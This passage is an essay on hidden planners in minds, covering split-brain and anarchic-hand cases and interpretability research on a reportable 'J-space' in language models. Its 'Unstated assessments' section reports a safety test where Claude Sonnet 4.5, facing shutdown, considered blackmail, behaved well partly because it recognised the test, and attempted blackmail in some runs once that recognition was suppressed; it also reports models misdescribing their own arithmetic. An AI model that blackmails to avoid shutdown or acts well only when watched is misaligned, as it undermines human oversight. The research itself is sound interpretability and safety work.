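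A longer evasion would be better evidence, but length alone isn't enough. Learned rewards can build up a long sequence, such as the drive home, if each step has repeatedly led to something good. The steps should be new, and at least one of the early ones should feel worse than the alternatives, so that it makes sense only because of what it prevents later. For example, the debtor might hear that the bank will start phoning customers on Saturday mornings, and sign up for a tedious Saturday bookkeeping course that doesn't allow phones. Dislike of the bank's logo couldn't explain that choice. If the debtor sincerely believed they just wanted to learn bookkeeping, the evasion would look a lot like the work of Pears's subsystem.

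One such story would be weak evidence, because people sign up for courses for many reasons, and the debtor might have had the idea consciously and then forgotten it. An experimenter could address both problems by giving people puzzles and telling them that a score for something they care about, such as their intelligence, will appear at the end. A combination of choices they had never used before would prevent the score from appearing, and they would have the information needed to work this out. Half of them would have reason to expect a bad score and half a good one, and a demanding spoken task would occupy everyone's attention throughout.

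If the people who expected a bad score found the combination more often on their first attempt, and could not say what it did when asked immediately afterwards, the result would be hard to explain by learned associations. If they could say what it did, they would only have been avoiding bad news in the ordinary conscious way.

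## Split brains and hands that act unbidden

Distracting people or hiding things from them separates background processing from their conscious choices only briefly and partially, but surgery and strokes can separate parts of a brain permanently. Some patients then have a hand that does things they can't explain or are trying to prevent.

### Testing one hemisphere at a time

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons occasionally cut it as a last resort against severe epilepsy. Most of these split-brain patients say they feel unchanged, and they seem ordinary to other people. But in the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found large effects by testing each hemisphere separately.

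Their method depends on how the brain is wired. Each hemisphere first receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and it mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. The patient looks at a dot while a picture appears on one side of it, too briefly for their eyes to move there. In most people, the information crosses the corpus callosum almost at once, but in a split-brain patient much of it stays in the hemisphere that received it.

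A split-brain patient who sees a spoon on the right can name it. If the spoon appears on the left, they typically say they saw nothing, but their left hand can pick out a spoon from a set of objects. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, though he had no idea why he drew it.

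Joe also learned to play a guessing game with himself. After a digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number until he got it right. This looks like one agent helping another, but de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the game just helped him find the word.

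### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left. He then had to choose matching pictures from a row he could see normally. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

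The shovel presumably matched the snow, but the snowy scene had not reached the hemisphere that produced his answer. That hemisphere had information about the claw and where the left hand was pointing, and the explanation fitted both. Neurologists call a sincere but invented account like this a confabulation. Gazzaniga attributes such accounts to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that explains behaviour whose causes it has no information about.

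A more recent patient, TJ, did something similar. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked her to copy patterns using coloured cubes. She couldn't even arrange four cubes in a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly copied five patterns out of six with her left hand. The observation was informal, as she made only two attempts with her right hand.

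These cases show that a sincere, fluent explanation of why someone acted can be wrong, and that the person may not notice any difference between inventing a reason and remembering one. They don't show that healthy people invent most of their reasons, because surgery had cut these patients off from information that the rest of us usually have. Still, the possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on self-reports, including language models' reports of how they did a sum. It also affects the background view, because someone who says "part of me wanted the evening to go badly" may be inventing an explanation, as the man with the shovel did, and the part may not exist.

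A patient's denial is also hard to interpret. Patients who say they saw nothing on the left can often say whether something appeared there, and where, if an experimenter asks. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these patients may have meant they saw nothing they could identify or name.

Choosing the shovel is better evidence about reports than about agency, since matching a shovel to snow takes only one association. TJ's cube task is more relevant to agency. To copy an unfamiliar pattern, a person has to compare the cubes with the picture and keep turning them until they match, which involves representing an outcome and adjusting the means. Her left hand did this well when her right hand couldn't, so her right hemisphere was probably doing most of the comparing and adjusting. But she had agreed to the task and could watch both hands, so the goal wasn't hidden from her.

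### One agent or two

The traditional conclusion is that the operation leaves two conscious agents in one head, only one of which can speak. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged this in *Split brain* after testing two patients with complete cuts. As expected, the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they reported the location, orientation and identity of things on either side well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This was also true when they were confident of their answers. The researchers take that confidence as a sign that the patients had seen the pictures consciously, and conclude that the operation splits perception but leaves one perceiver.

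The side a picture appeared on still affected performance. One patient was better at matching pictures to each other when they were on his left, and better at matching pictures to words when they were on his right. But how he answered made no difference, whereas one would expect the hand he used to matter if each hemisphere were a separate agent with its own hand.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two agents could produce the same results by cooperating. They gave three ways this could happen:

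- One hemisphere might pass hints to the other by slight movements of the eyes or face, which they call cross-cueing.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, at least for simple pointing.
- Deeper parts of the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, might carry rough information about where things are.

The patient LB shows how effective cross-cueing can be. He could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Someone who looked only at his accuracy would have thought that information about the digit had passed directly between his hemispheres. Volz and colleagues criticize the 2017 paper for not reporting response times for the spoken answers, which might have revealed a similar strategy.

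Their evidence for two streams of consciousness is less conclusive than they suggest. Split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when half of it went to each hemisphere, while other people searched no faster. In another experiment, patients could remember two patterns at once, one on each side, but the comparison group couldn't. Both results show that the hemispheres can process information independently. But as de Haan and colleagues note, many unconscious processes run independently in a healthy brain too, so it doesn't follow that there are two agents.

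Studies disagree on whether the operation removes the delay that occurs when a second response has to wait for the first. In 1994, Harold Pashler and colleagues gave split-brain patients one task for each hemisphere and found that the second response was still delayed. In 2008, Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues reported that responses could be selected in parallel after the operation. If the delay does persist, at least part of its cause must lie outside the corpus callosum, and the two hemispheres do not plan fully independently.

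de Haan and colleagues include people from both sides of this dispute, and they agree that the evidence doesn't settle it. They propose asking each hemisphere to choose freely among four options by imagining something different for each, and reading both choices from a brain scan at the same time. Two independent agents with no favourites would agree about a quarter of the time, or on about 5 rounds out of 20. The chance of their agreeing on 15 or more would be about four in a million. But high agreement could also come from shared habits, since both hemispheres have lived the same life and may like the same option. Frequent disagreement would be more informative, because a single agent would then have to be making two different choices at once.

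### A centimetre of fibres

Callosotomies are now rare, but Bekir and colleagues tested four patients from a new group in Germany. Three had a completely severed corpus callosum, while the fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole structure but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming dangerously congested.

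In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate either the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. Guessing would have been right 20 to 25% of the time.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
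| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT also did well on every other test, including those thought to require the missing fibres. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in brain scans. According to PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, they compared four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts to 100 healthy adults. Activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated after a partial cut but was widely disrupted after a complete one.

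Bekir and colleagues think their results count against Pinto's claim that control of the body stays unified after a complete cut. They may be right, but their three patients had surgery between six months and three years before the tests, while Pinto's two had it decades before, as Discover magazine notes. Patients may get better at passing information between the hemispheres over time. Some tests were also very short. For example, NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure because it just misses the usual threshold for doing better than chance.

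BT's case makes split-brain patients a poor model for healthy people with hidden planners. If one centimetre of fibres can join two hemispheres this well, the hemispheres of a healthy brain are unlikely to be separate enough to produce a second planner. Any second planner would have to exist despite thorough connections between the brain's parts. Even clear proof of two agents after a complete cut would be compatible with the serial view, because global workspace theory seems to imply that the cut leaves each hemisphere with its own workspace. The surgery would then have turned one serial planner into two.

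### How many minds

Philosophers have drawn very different conclusions from these patients. In 1971, Thomas Nagel argued that split-brain patients don't have any whole number of minds. He thought the right hemisphere's behavior was too intelligent to dismiss as automatic, so he rejected the view that only the left hemisphere has a mind. Two minds would explain the experiments, but not why patients are so well coordinated the rest of the time. And flashing a picture on a screen doesn't seem like enough to create a second mind that exists only during the experiments.

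The best evidence for Nagel's view is that the patients' unity varies from task to task. Most can't say whether shapes on the left and right match. But they can usually tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would join up if extended, and they see a dot jump from one side to the other. If unity comes in degrees, there may be no definite number of minds to count.

Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) that a split-brain patient is one person with two thinkers. Each thinker has its own beliefs and intentions, and they influence each other partly as separate people do, through what their shared body does. But neither thinks of itself as distinct from the other, and both take themselves to be the one person with that body. Joe's guessing game and LB's counting are good evidence for two thinkers. There is also evidence for one person: both hemispheres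 can recognise a photograph of the patient's own face, and no right hemisphere has used the hand it controls to object that someone else is speaking.

Tim Bayne proposed in 2008 that split-brain patients have a single consciousness that switches between hemispheres. His best evidence comes from pictures that join the left half of one face to the right half of another. Patients mostly went by the half on their right when they had to attach a name to the face, but they went by the half on their left when they had to find the same face among others, whichever hand they pointed with. We would expect this if the task determined which hemisphere was conscious. The patients who remembered two patterns at once are harder for Bayne to explain, though one hemisphere might have stored its pattern unconsciously.

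Bayne's account suits the serial view best because it posits a single center of control that can move. But the number of conscious subjects may differ from the number of planners. Two streams of consciousness could both work by association rather than planning, and an unconscious planner could exist alongside a single consciousness. Nagel seems right that the evidence doesn't require us to settle on a number of conscious subjects. We can still ask which parts of the brain represented the goal of a particular task, such as copying a pattern with cubes, and which had access to the result.

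Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on one patient. His automatic visual processing seemed to be split between the hemispheres, but information crossed between them when he had to approach the task deliberately because a second stimulus determined what he should do with the first. This would support the serial view's idea that deliberate control combines information that automatic processing keeps separate, if other patients show the same pattern.

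### Hands that patients disown

In patients with anarchic hand, one hand makes complete, skilful movements that they don't intend. In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) describes having dinner with one of these patients, Mrs GP. To her dismay, her left hand picked up leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. Later, while she was begging it to stop embarrassing her, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was eating. Her right hand intervened, and in the struggle the ice cream fell on the floor.

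These patients know the hand is theirs but don't feel that they are the ones acting. Della Sala calls this "anarchic hand" to distinguish it from "alien hand", which he regards as a different syndrome, though many people use the terms interchangeably.

When Della Sala and his colleagues reviewed 39 cases of anarchic hand, most had damage on the inner surface of the frontal lobe opposite the hand, centred on the supplementary motor area. For years, many neurologists thought that damage to the corpus callosum caused the syndrome, because some split-brain patients also have an anarchic hand for a while after surgery. On that theory, the left hand acts unbidden because the left hemisphere can no longer direct it. But Della Sala and other researchers have seen right-handed patients whose right hand was anarchic.

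The supplementary motor area helps to start movements that come from a person's own intentions, while the neighbouring premotor cortex is more involved in movements that respond to something outside the person. In one experiment, monkeys pressed the same buttons in the same order, either from memory or by following lights. Cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and cells in the premotor cortex were more active when they followed the lights. Della Sala therefore thinks that after damage to the supplementary motor area, whatever is in front of the opposite hand controls its movements. Later case studies suggest that the syndrome is more varied, and that damage elsewhere produces somewhat different symptoms.

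Damage to the area on both sides can cause utilisation behaviour, in which people can't help using the objects they see. A patient of the French neurologist François Lhermitte saw a syringe in his surgery and picked it up. Lhermitte lowered his trousers, and she bent down to give him the injection. One of Della Sala's patients, who had just had a meal, peeled and ate an apple that he thought belonged to the examiner. Asked why, he said, "Because it is here." He later emptied the examiner's wallet and read out what was in it, while agreeing that the wallet wasn't his.

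On Della Sala's account, objects trigger the behaviour in both conditions. The difference is that Mrs GP was horrified, while the man with the apple saw nothing to object to. Della Sala suggests that people with anarchic hand still have one working supplementary motor area, and so keep some access to their own intentions. If so, the conflict that makes an anarchic hand look like a second agent arises because the healthy part of the brain opposes the hand's actions, and it is little evidence of whether the hand has a goal. Unlike the man who chose the shovel, the man with the apple didn't invent a better reason, and his answer was probably close to the truth.

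### A goal or a trigger

Mrs GP's ice cream could suggest a hidden desire for it, but the fish bones are harder to explain that way, because people don't normally want to eat leftover bones. A routine of moving things from plate to mouth would produce this mistake, much as the digger wasp goes on inspecting a burrow it has just inspected.

Another patient couldn't settle on a television channel because whenever his right hand chose one, his left hand pressed a different button. This sounds like a disagreement about what to watch, and an observer could test that by recording the channels. If the left hand kept returning to the football whatever channel the right hand had chosen, its movements would be directed at a goal. If it pressed whichever button was nearest, the layout of the remote control would be enough to explain the changes.

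*Anarchic hand syndrome*, a study of one patient, supports the idea of a trigger. The patient pressed buttons in sequence, and the anarchic left hand did worse when the cue for the next button appeared only after the movement had begun. In a second task, an irrelevant object beside the target disrupted that hand more than the other. The paper concludes that the hand relies too heavily on conspicuous things around it. This fits Della Sala's account, but the patient was trying to do both tasks, and unbidden movements might work differently.

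Experiments on rats suggest a more direct test. In the 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate that food away from the lever. When the researchers returned the lever, they withheld the food so the rats couldn't learn from new results. Rats with moderate training pressed it less, which suggests that they had been pressing it to get the food. Rats with much more training pressed it about as much as before, as expected of a habit.

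The man who ate an apple straight after a meal looks more like the overtrained rats, although he did say that he might be a little hungry. To test an anarchic hand, one could let the patient eat ice cream until they were sick of it, then put more within reach. If the hand still grabbed it, the movement would probably be an automatic routine. If the hand left the ice cream alone but still grabbed other things, its movements would seem to depend on their purpose.

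Even that wouldn't show planning, since a full stomach could weaken a trigger directly. A better test would put the ice cream under an unfamiliar cover that opens only if it is first pushed away. A planning process that had seen how the cover worked should push it away on the first attempt, whereas a triggered hand should fumble at the cover, or leave it and take the nearest spoon.

In most tests for hidden planners, the person's own conscious planning could produce the same result. In this test, the patient would be pleading with the hand to stop, so it would be hard to attribute the hand's success to the patient's planning. Tyler Burge could still say that only the whole organism acts, but something in that organism would have found a means to an end that the person was trying to prevent. The anarchic hands Della Sala describes do nothing close to this, as they take what is in front of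 them by the obvious route.

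## Silent computation in a language model

Neurologists have to infer an anarchic hand's goal from what it grabs, but researchers can look inside a language model. They can read an activation, replace part of it and run the same text again, which Dehaene and Naccache say remains a dream for neuroscientists. This lets researchers check what an unreported computation does and whether the model could have reported it.

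Gurnee and colleagues did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They found a small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, and called it the J-space. A plan in the J-space would be like the surprise party that someone silently plans on the bus. A plan that ran entirely outside the J-space would be much better evidence for the background view.

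### Reading what a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues began with report, the usual test of conscious access in people. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. One way to find them is to change an activation slightly and measure the effect on the model's final activations. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, which is where the J comes from.

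A single text could give a misleading result. Suppose it contains the instruction "if the animal is a dog, answer B". Strengthening the activation for *dog* would then make the model more likely to say "B", but only in this text. So they averaged the effect over a thousand texts, and over the positions within each text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

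Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging mostly removes the link between *dog* and "B" and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output "dog".

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then convert it into word scores, as the model itself does after its last layer:

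$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *norm* rescales the vector, the fixed matrix $W_U$ gives each token a score, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those the activation generally disposes the model to output. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and reads every layer as if it already used the last layer's format. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". *Spider* appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens, while *spiders* appeared at layer 21 with the J-lens and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before *legs* and *claws* replaced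 it.

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations one can build by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. In Sonnet 4.5, it behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers show the next token instead. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in the activations.

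### Nine, then seven

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". While the model was partway through "crookedly", the readout went from *arithmetic* and *math* to *nine* and then, at later layers, to *seven*. In the last layers it changed to *edly*, the rest of the word, and the model wrote neither number.

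The model did a sum while doing another task and didn't report it, so this is a clear case of background computation. But the goal came from the instruction, so the sum isn't evidence that some part of the model had a goal of its own.

Without an instruction to think about a concept or a sum, the target almost never reached the top of the model's readout. With the instruction, it did so on a substantial share of trials, generally more often in larger models. Telling the model to ignore a concept also activated that concept to some extent, much as people think of a white bear when told not to.

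Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model can report what is in its J-space by telling it that they might have implanted a thought and asking what the thought was. They added the J-lens vector for a word such as *lightning* while the model processed the question. In most trials, the model named the right word and did not produce it earlier in its reply.

They also tested whether the J-space is special in this respect. They split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into the part inside the J-space, which contained only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. Across all the categories they tested, swapping the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared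 when they held the relevant parts of the J-space at their original values. So most of what the model represents about a concept seems able to reach its reports only through the J-space.

### Changing a step in the middle

The word *nine* could appear in a readout without the model using it to reach *seven*. To test whether models use such intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues gave them prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal to answer, but the word *spider* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped *spider* for *ant* in the J-space, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

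The swap leaves the rest of the activation alone. Suppose the activation has a strength of 5 along the vector for *spider* and 1 along the vector for *ant*. The new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V$ contains the two vectors, $c$ is the pair of strengths (5, 1), and $\sigma(c)$ is the same pair in reverse order, (1, 5). The difference is (−4, 4), so the swap removes four units of *spider* and adds four of *ant*.

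They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the answer that matched the replacement the most likely one in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. The vector for *spider* might contain a bit of *eight*, so that swapping the animals changes the answer directly, but then both swaps should start to work at the same layer.

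Gurnee and colleagues then built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens by averaging the model's activations over texts that implied the concept in different ways. Typically only 10–15% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space part fixed, the figure fell to 6%. Apparently, changing the remainder works mainly because later layers derive the new concept from it and put that concept in the J-space, so a second route outside the J-space probably contributes little to these answers.

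Longer chains show the same order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. People were at chance when they had to chain two operations on a digit they hadn't seen, but that digit was a faint signal, whereas the model had the whole sum in its prompt. More narrowly, both results suggest that chaining new steps needs something like a workspace.

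A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped *France* for *China* in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the J-space, and it worked poorly for number words. The J-lens may have the wrong vectors for small numbers, or the model may handle them outside the J-space, in which case it does some useful arithmetic that the lens can't detect.

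In another experiment, the J-space contained a decision as well as facts. The model read a list of past choices ending in A and was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose A or B. The readout contained *repeat* or *switch*, whichever fitted the outcome, and swapping one for the other reversed the model's choice. However, the simple rule "repeat after a good result, otherwise switch" predicts the choices as well as any goal does, so this experiment doesn't distinguish an agent from a device.

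### Work that bypasses the J-space

Some tasks depend on the same information as these but are unaffected by changes to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language, and swapped *Spanish* for *French* in the J-space while the model was reading the question. In a second experiment, they used a passage with lines of roughly equal length and replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties. The table gives the results for one passage of each type.

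| Task | Is the language or count in the J-space? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | None: the model goes on in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | None: the model still detects a French sentence |
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
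| Continue the text and break the line in the right place | No | None |
| Give the length of the line | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F becomes S |

They found much the same pattern across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The word *Spanish* was in the J-space even when the model only had to continue the text, and swapping it made no difference. So a supervisor who finds a concept in the J-space can't conclude that the model is using it for its current task.

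Line length is a better example of hidden work. To break lines in the right place, the model has to track their length, but the count doesn't enter the J-space unless a question requires it. The model can report the count when asked, but it reports a copy, and changing that copy doesn't affect where the line breaks. This is a little like the visual illusion that changes what people say about an object's size without affecting how they reach for it.

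The line-breaking process tracks a quantity and acts when that quantity nears a limit, as a thermostat does. The experiment gave it no obstacle or choice of means, so we can explain what it does by its function, without assuming it has a goal.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, performance on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, pick the odd word out of a group, find an answer in a passage and do multiple-choice tests about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less need to hold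 the intermediate results internally.

*J-Space* points out that removing more vectors, or removing them at later layers, can also damage the model's coherence, so the effect isn't perfectly selective. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task, for a language model, as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be circular to conclude that automatic tasks bypass it. The interesting result is that the tasks that bypass it mostly resemble human habits, like carrying on in the same language. The match isn't exact, since performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests survived the removal but recall of facts without a list of options did not.

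Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests based on experiments with people. One adapted trace conditioning, the procedure with a gap between the tone and the puff of air. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" might always end in "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes it harder for the model to predict the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent.

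In another test, the model read a passage that hinted at France and was asked either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing *France* from the earlier workspace layers barely affected its ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when asked for a different one. The J-space therefore seems to help the model hold back an obvious response as well as reason, much as people need to notice a habit before they can stop it.

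### Unstated assessments

The J-space also matters in practice to anyone who supervises a model by reading its output. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. *Fake* and *fictional* appeared in the readout near the beginning. *Leverage* and *blackmail* appeared as the model read the emails about the affair, then *threat* and *survival* when it read about the shutdown.

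The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens vectors for words that marked the situation as artificial. After this change, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. But Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, objects in his commentary that the change may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. What a model writes affects what it does next, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the silent assessment.

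Another experiment comes closer to suggesting two agents in one model. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, giving the option it had rejected. *BUT* appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. This signal is better evidence that the model detects a conflict than that a subagent acts on one. An agent with a goal would do something to bring it about, and the signal had no visible effect on what the model wrote.

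None of this rules out harmful processes elsewhere in the model. Gurnee and colleagues say that a misaligned behaviour, if training had reinforced it enough, might run without the J-space, as line-breaking does. Such a behaviour could do damage without any planning. For example, a language model that had learned to leave a certain kind of flaw in its code might do so at every opportunity, just as the digger wasp repeats its inspection. The J-lens can also miss plans whose main concept has no single-token name. The idea of a prompt injection, a hidden instruction in text that the model reads, shows up only as the separate words *prompt* and *injection*.

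### A sum and the model's account of it

A model can also give a false account of a computation it carried out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how an earlier Claude model adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

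Dehaene and Naccache compare this with cases in which people invent explanations for their actions, as the split-brain patient did with the shovel and the chicken shed. The model's explanation presumably comes from the many descriptions of addition in its training text.

The J-space may help explain how a model could report a result correctly and be wrong about the method. When Opus 4.5 worked out the longer sum, the readout contained 21, 42 and 49, but nothing about how the model had got 21 from 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache think reports from the J-space may have this limit, though they say nobody has documented it well enough yet. To check, researchers would have to trace the routes a model takes to its answer and read its J-space during the same sum.

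The two routes should not be called subagents. They run in parallel and the model doesn't report them, but they contribute different information to one answer, and neither adapts to bring about an outcome of its own. They show that background computation can be powerful, and coherent in the loose sense, without being agency.

### A partial replication

All these J-space results come from Anthropic's researchers working on Anthropic's models, so independent tests are important. Nanda and two junior colleagues used only 25 short texts to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The model had moderate success at holding a concept in mind while copying text, and the experiments in which it worked through an intermediate concept in another language replicated well.

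The results most relevant to planning did not hold up as well. The arithmetic experiments failed, as did those on choosing a rhyme before writing the line. For questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy. If a model represents both *France* and *Paris* as a general Frenchness plus something else, changing *France* also changes *Paris*, whether or not the model reasons from one to the other. He adds that the failures may have come from mistakes in his team's experiments or from Qwen being the weaker model.

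Nanda is nevertheless convinced that language models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. Nanda seems right about the working memory. How much multi-step reasoning happens there is less certain, because the best evidence comes from a single company's models.

His team also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" in Qwen's readouts on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text, which the original paper had not reported. When the team pushed activations away from these tokens, the model became less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with advice about nutrition. The tokens may mark a process that the model starts when it needs to work out what kind of text it is reading. Starting such a process would be closer to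 choosing a means than anything in the copying experiment, but the team warns that the tokens might only indicate confusion.

### A workspace or a set of useful representations

The serial view requires both reportable representations and something that brings them together, so that one plan can occupy it and keep others out. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three relevant claims. The weakest, for which they think the evidence is strong, is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects everything else. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace of the kind global workspace theory describes, which connects separate modules and broadcasts to all of them.

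Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream but aren't convinced. One sign is that a few of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, seem to specialise in J-space content. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, the rate at which the model could name an implanted thought fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling other heads caused no such drop. Butlin and colleagues reply that these heads might carry only parts of the J-space. They also note that the J-lens selects representations with large effects, so the influence of these representations is unsurprising and could come from unrelated mechanisms.

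Dehaene and Naccache's main concern, raised in their first draft, was that the paper hadn't shown anything like ignition, the sudden jump in brain activity when something becomes conscious. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From the layer where the workspace begins, it was usually close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. This partly answers the objection, although Dehaene and Naccache still think that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They suggest showing a model images at different levels of contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

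Capacity matters just as much to the serial view, because a workspace that held many plans at once wouldn't have to process them one after another. Around 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time, compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, but many of these vectors belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two at a single layer. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

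The apparent limit of one topic at a time isn't strict. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can think about two concepts at once when told to, even at a single token position. It has more difficulty holding a concept in mind while doing multi-step arithmetic. So demanding work appears to crowd the J-space, as we would expect on the serial view, without excluding everything else. Nobody has yet given a model two plans with incompatible goals and tested whether both can make progress.

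Dehaene and Naccache also wonder whether someone could divide a model so that it has two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. Researchers could then read both sides directly, so one side could not pass hints to the other unnoticed.

### Moral status

If a model has something like conscious access, it may also have interests that people ought to take into account. Butlin and colleagues consider the J-space experiments the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on their internal mechanisms. But they remain highly uncertain, and think the results make it only modestly more likely that these models have experiences.

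They give two reasons for the increase. First, some philosophers and neuroscientists, including Dehaene and Naccache, hold that consciousness is nothing more than access, so on their view evidence of access is evidence of consciousness. Second, even if access and experience are different, the results show that training can produce more human-like structures than most people expected, which should make us less confident that it can't produce experience too.

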